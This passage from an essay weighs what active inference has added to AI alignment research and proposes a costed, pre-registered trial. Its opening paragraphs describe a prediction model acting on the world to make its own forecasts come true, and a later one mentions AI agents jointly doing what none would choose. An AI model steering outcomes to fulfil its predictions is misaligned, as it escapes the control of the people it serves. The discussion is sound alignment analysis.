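Kulveit added to the simulator view the idea that a model might reduce its errors by acting to change the world. This is the best candidate for an idea that alignment researchers lacked, because some of them were relying on language models being passive. But the idea already existed in alignment research in another form. Janus compared Kulveit's closed loop to the "Predict-O-Matic", from a story Demski published in 2019 about a prediction machine that might learn to make its own forecasts come true. People discussing language models did not always apply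 this idea. Active inference may have helped Kulveit notice that it was relevant to language models, which is useful, but a smaller contribution than supplying the idea.

In the same exchange, Janus made a proposal that does depend on active inference. It was to give a model a fixed belief that everything will turn out well by human standards, then let it act to make the belief true. Kulveit answered that any successful approach to alignment will probably need features like this. He imagined a helper that cares whether a person's predictions come true and has a fixed expectation that the person will like the results. That expectation would rule out some outcomes that match the predictions but that the person would hate. But the model would need an accurate idea of what "well" means, and Janus acknowledged that the plan still requires solving the whole alignment problem.

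Byrnes had the opposite experience to Janus. He says that much of his progress in understanding the brain came from unlearning ideas he had picked up from a book on predictive processing. Like Janus's, this is one person's account, and Byrnes may have learned something by working out why he disagreed. For example, his distinction between forecasting an outcome and causing it came out of that disagreement. Still, his case shows that studying the theory, besides taking time, can leave a reader with ideas he later has to unlearn.

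### What a fair trial would take

The main cost of a trial would be staff. Sennesh needed two years with the literature and Millidge a doctorate, so hiring researchers who already know the mathematics would be cheaper than training newcomers. Some may be available now that VERSES has stopped its research. Three people for two years, at perhaps $250,000 a year each including overheads, would cost $1.5 million. Computing would add little at first, since AXIOM ran on one graphics processor. Losing the alignment work those people would otherwise have done would matter more than the money.

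They would need to work with sceptics who know the alternatives, and choose problems with checkable answers. For boundaries, a third party could build simulated worlds containing moving agents, drifting rocks and fragile bubbles, and keep a record of which is which. One group would look for the agents with a method based on active inference, another with Pearl's causal tools, and another with a simple program that tracks whatever moves together. The groups should be scored on worlds that none of them had seen.

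For hierarchical agency, the researchers could give several AI agents a shared task and predict when the group will do something that none of its members would choose alone. To pass, the theory would have to predict these failures before they happen, and more reliably than ordinary game theory does. Redescribing each failure afterwards would not be enough.

The new measure or warning would also have to be usable by alignment researchers who had never heard of free energy. It would still count in favour of active inference, provided that active inference had led people to it and the other approaches had not. The organisers should fix the predictions, the priors and the end date before starting, since otherwise advocates could answer any poor result by choosing different priors.
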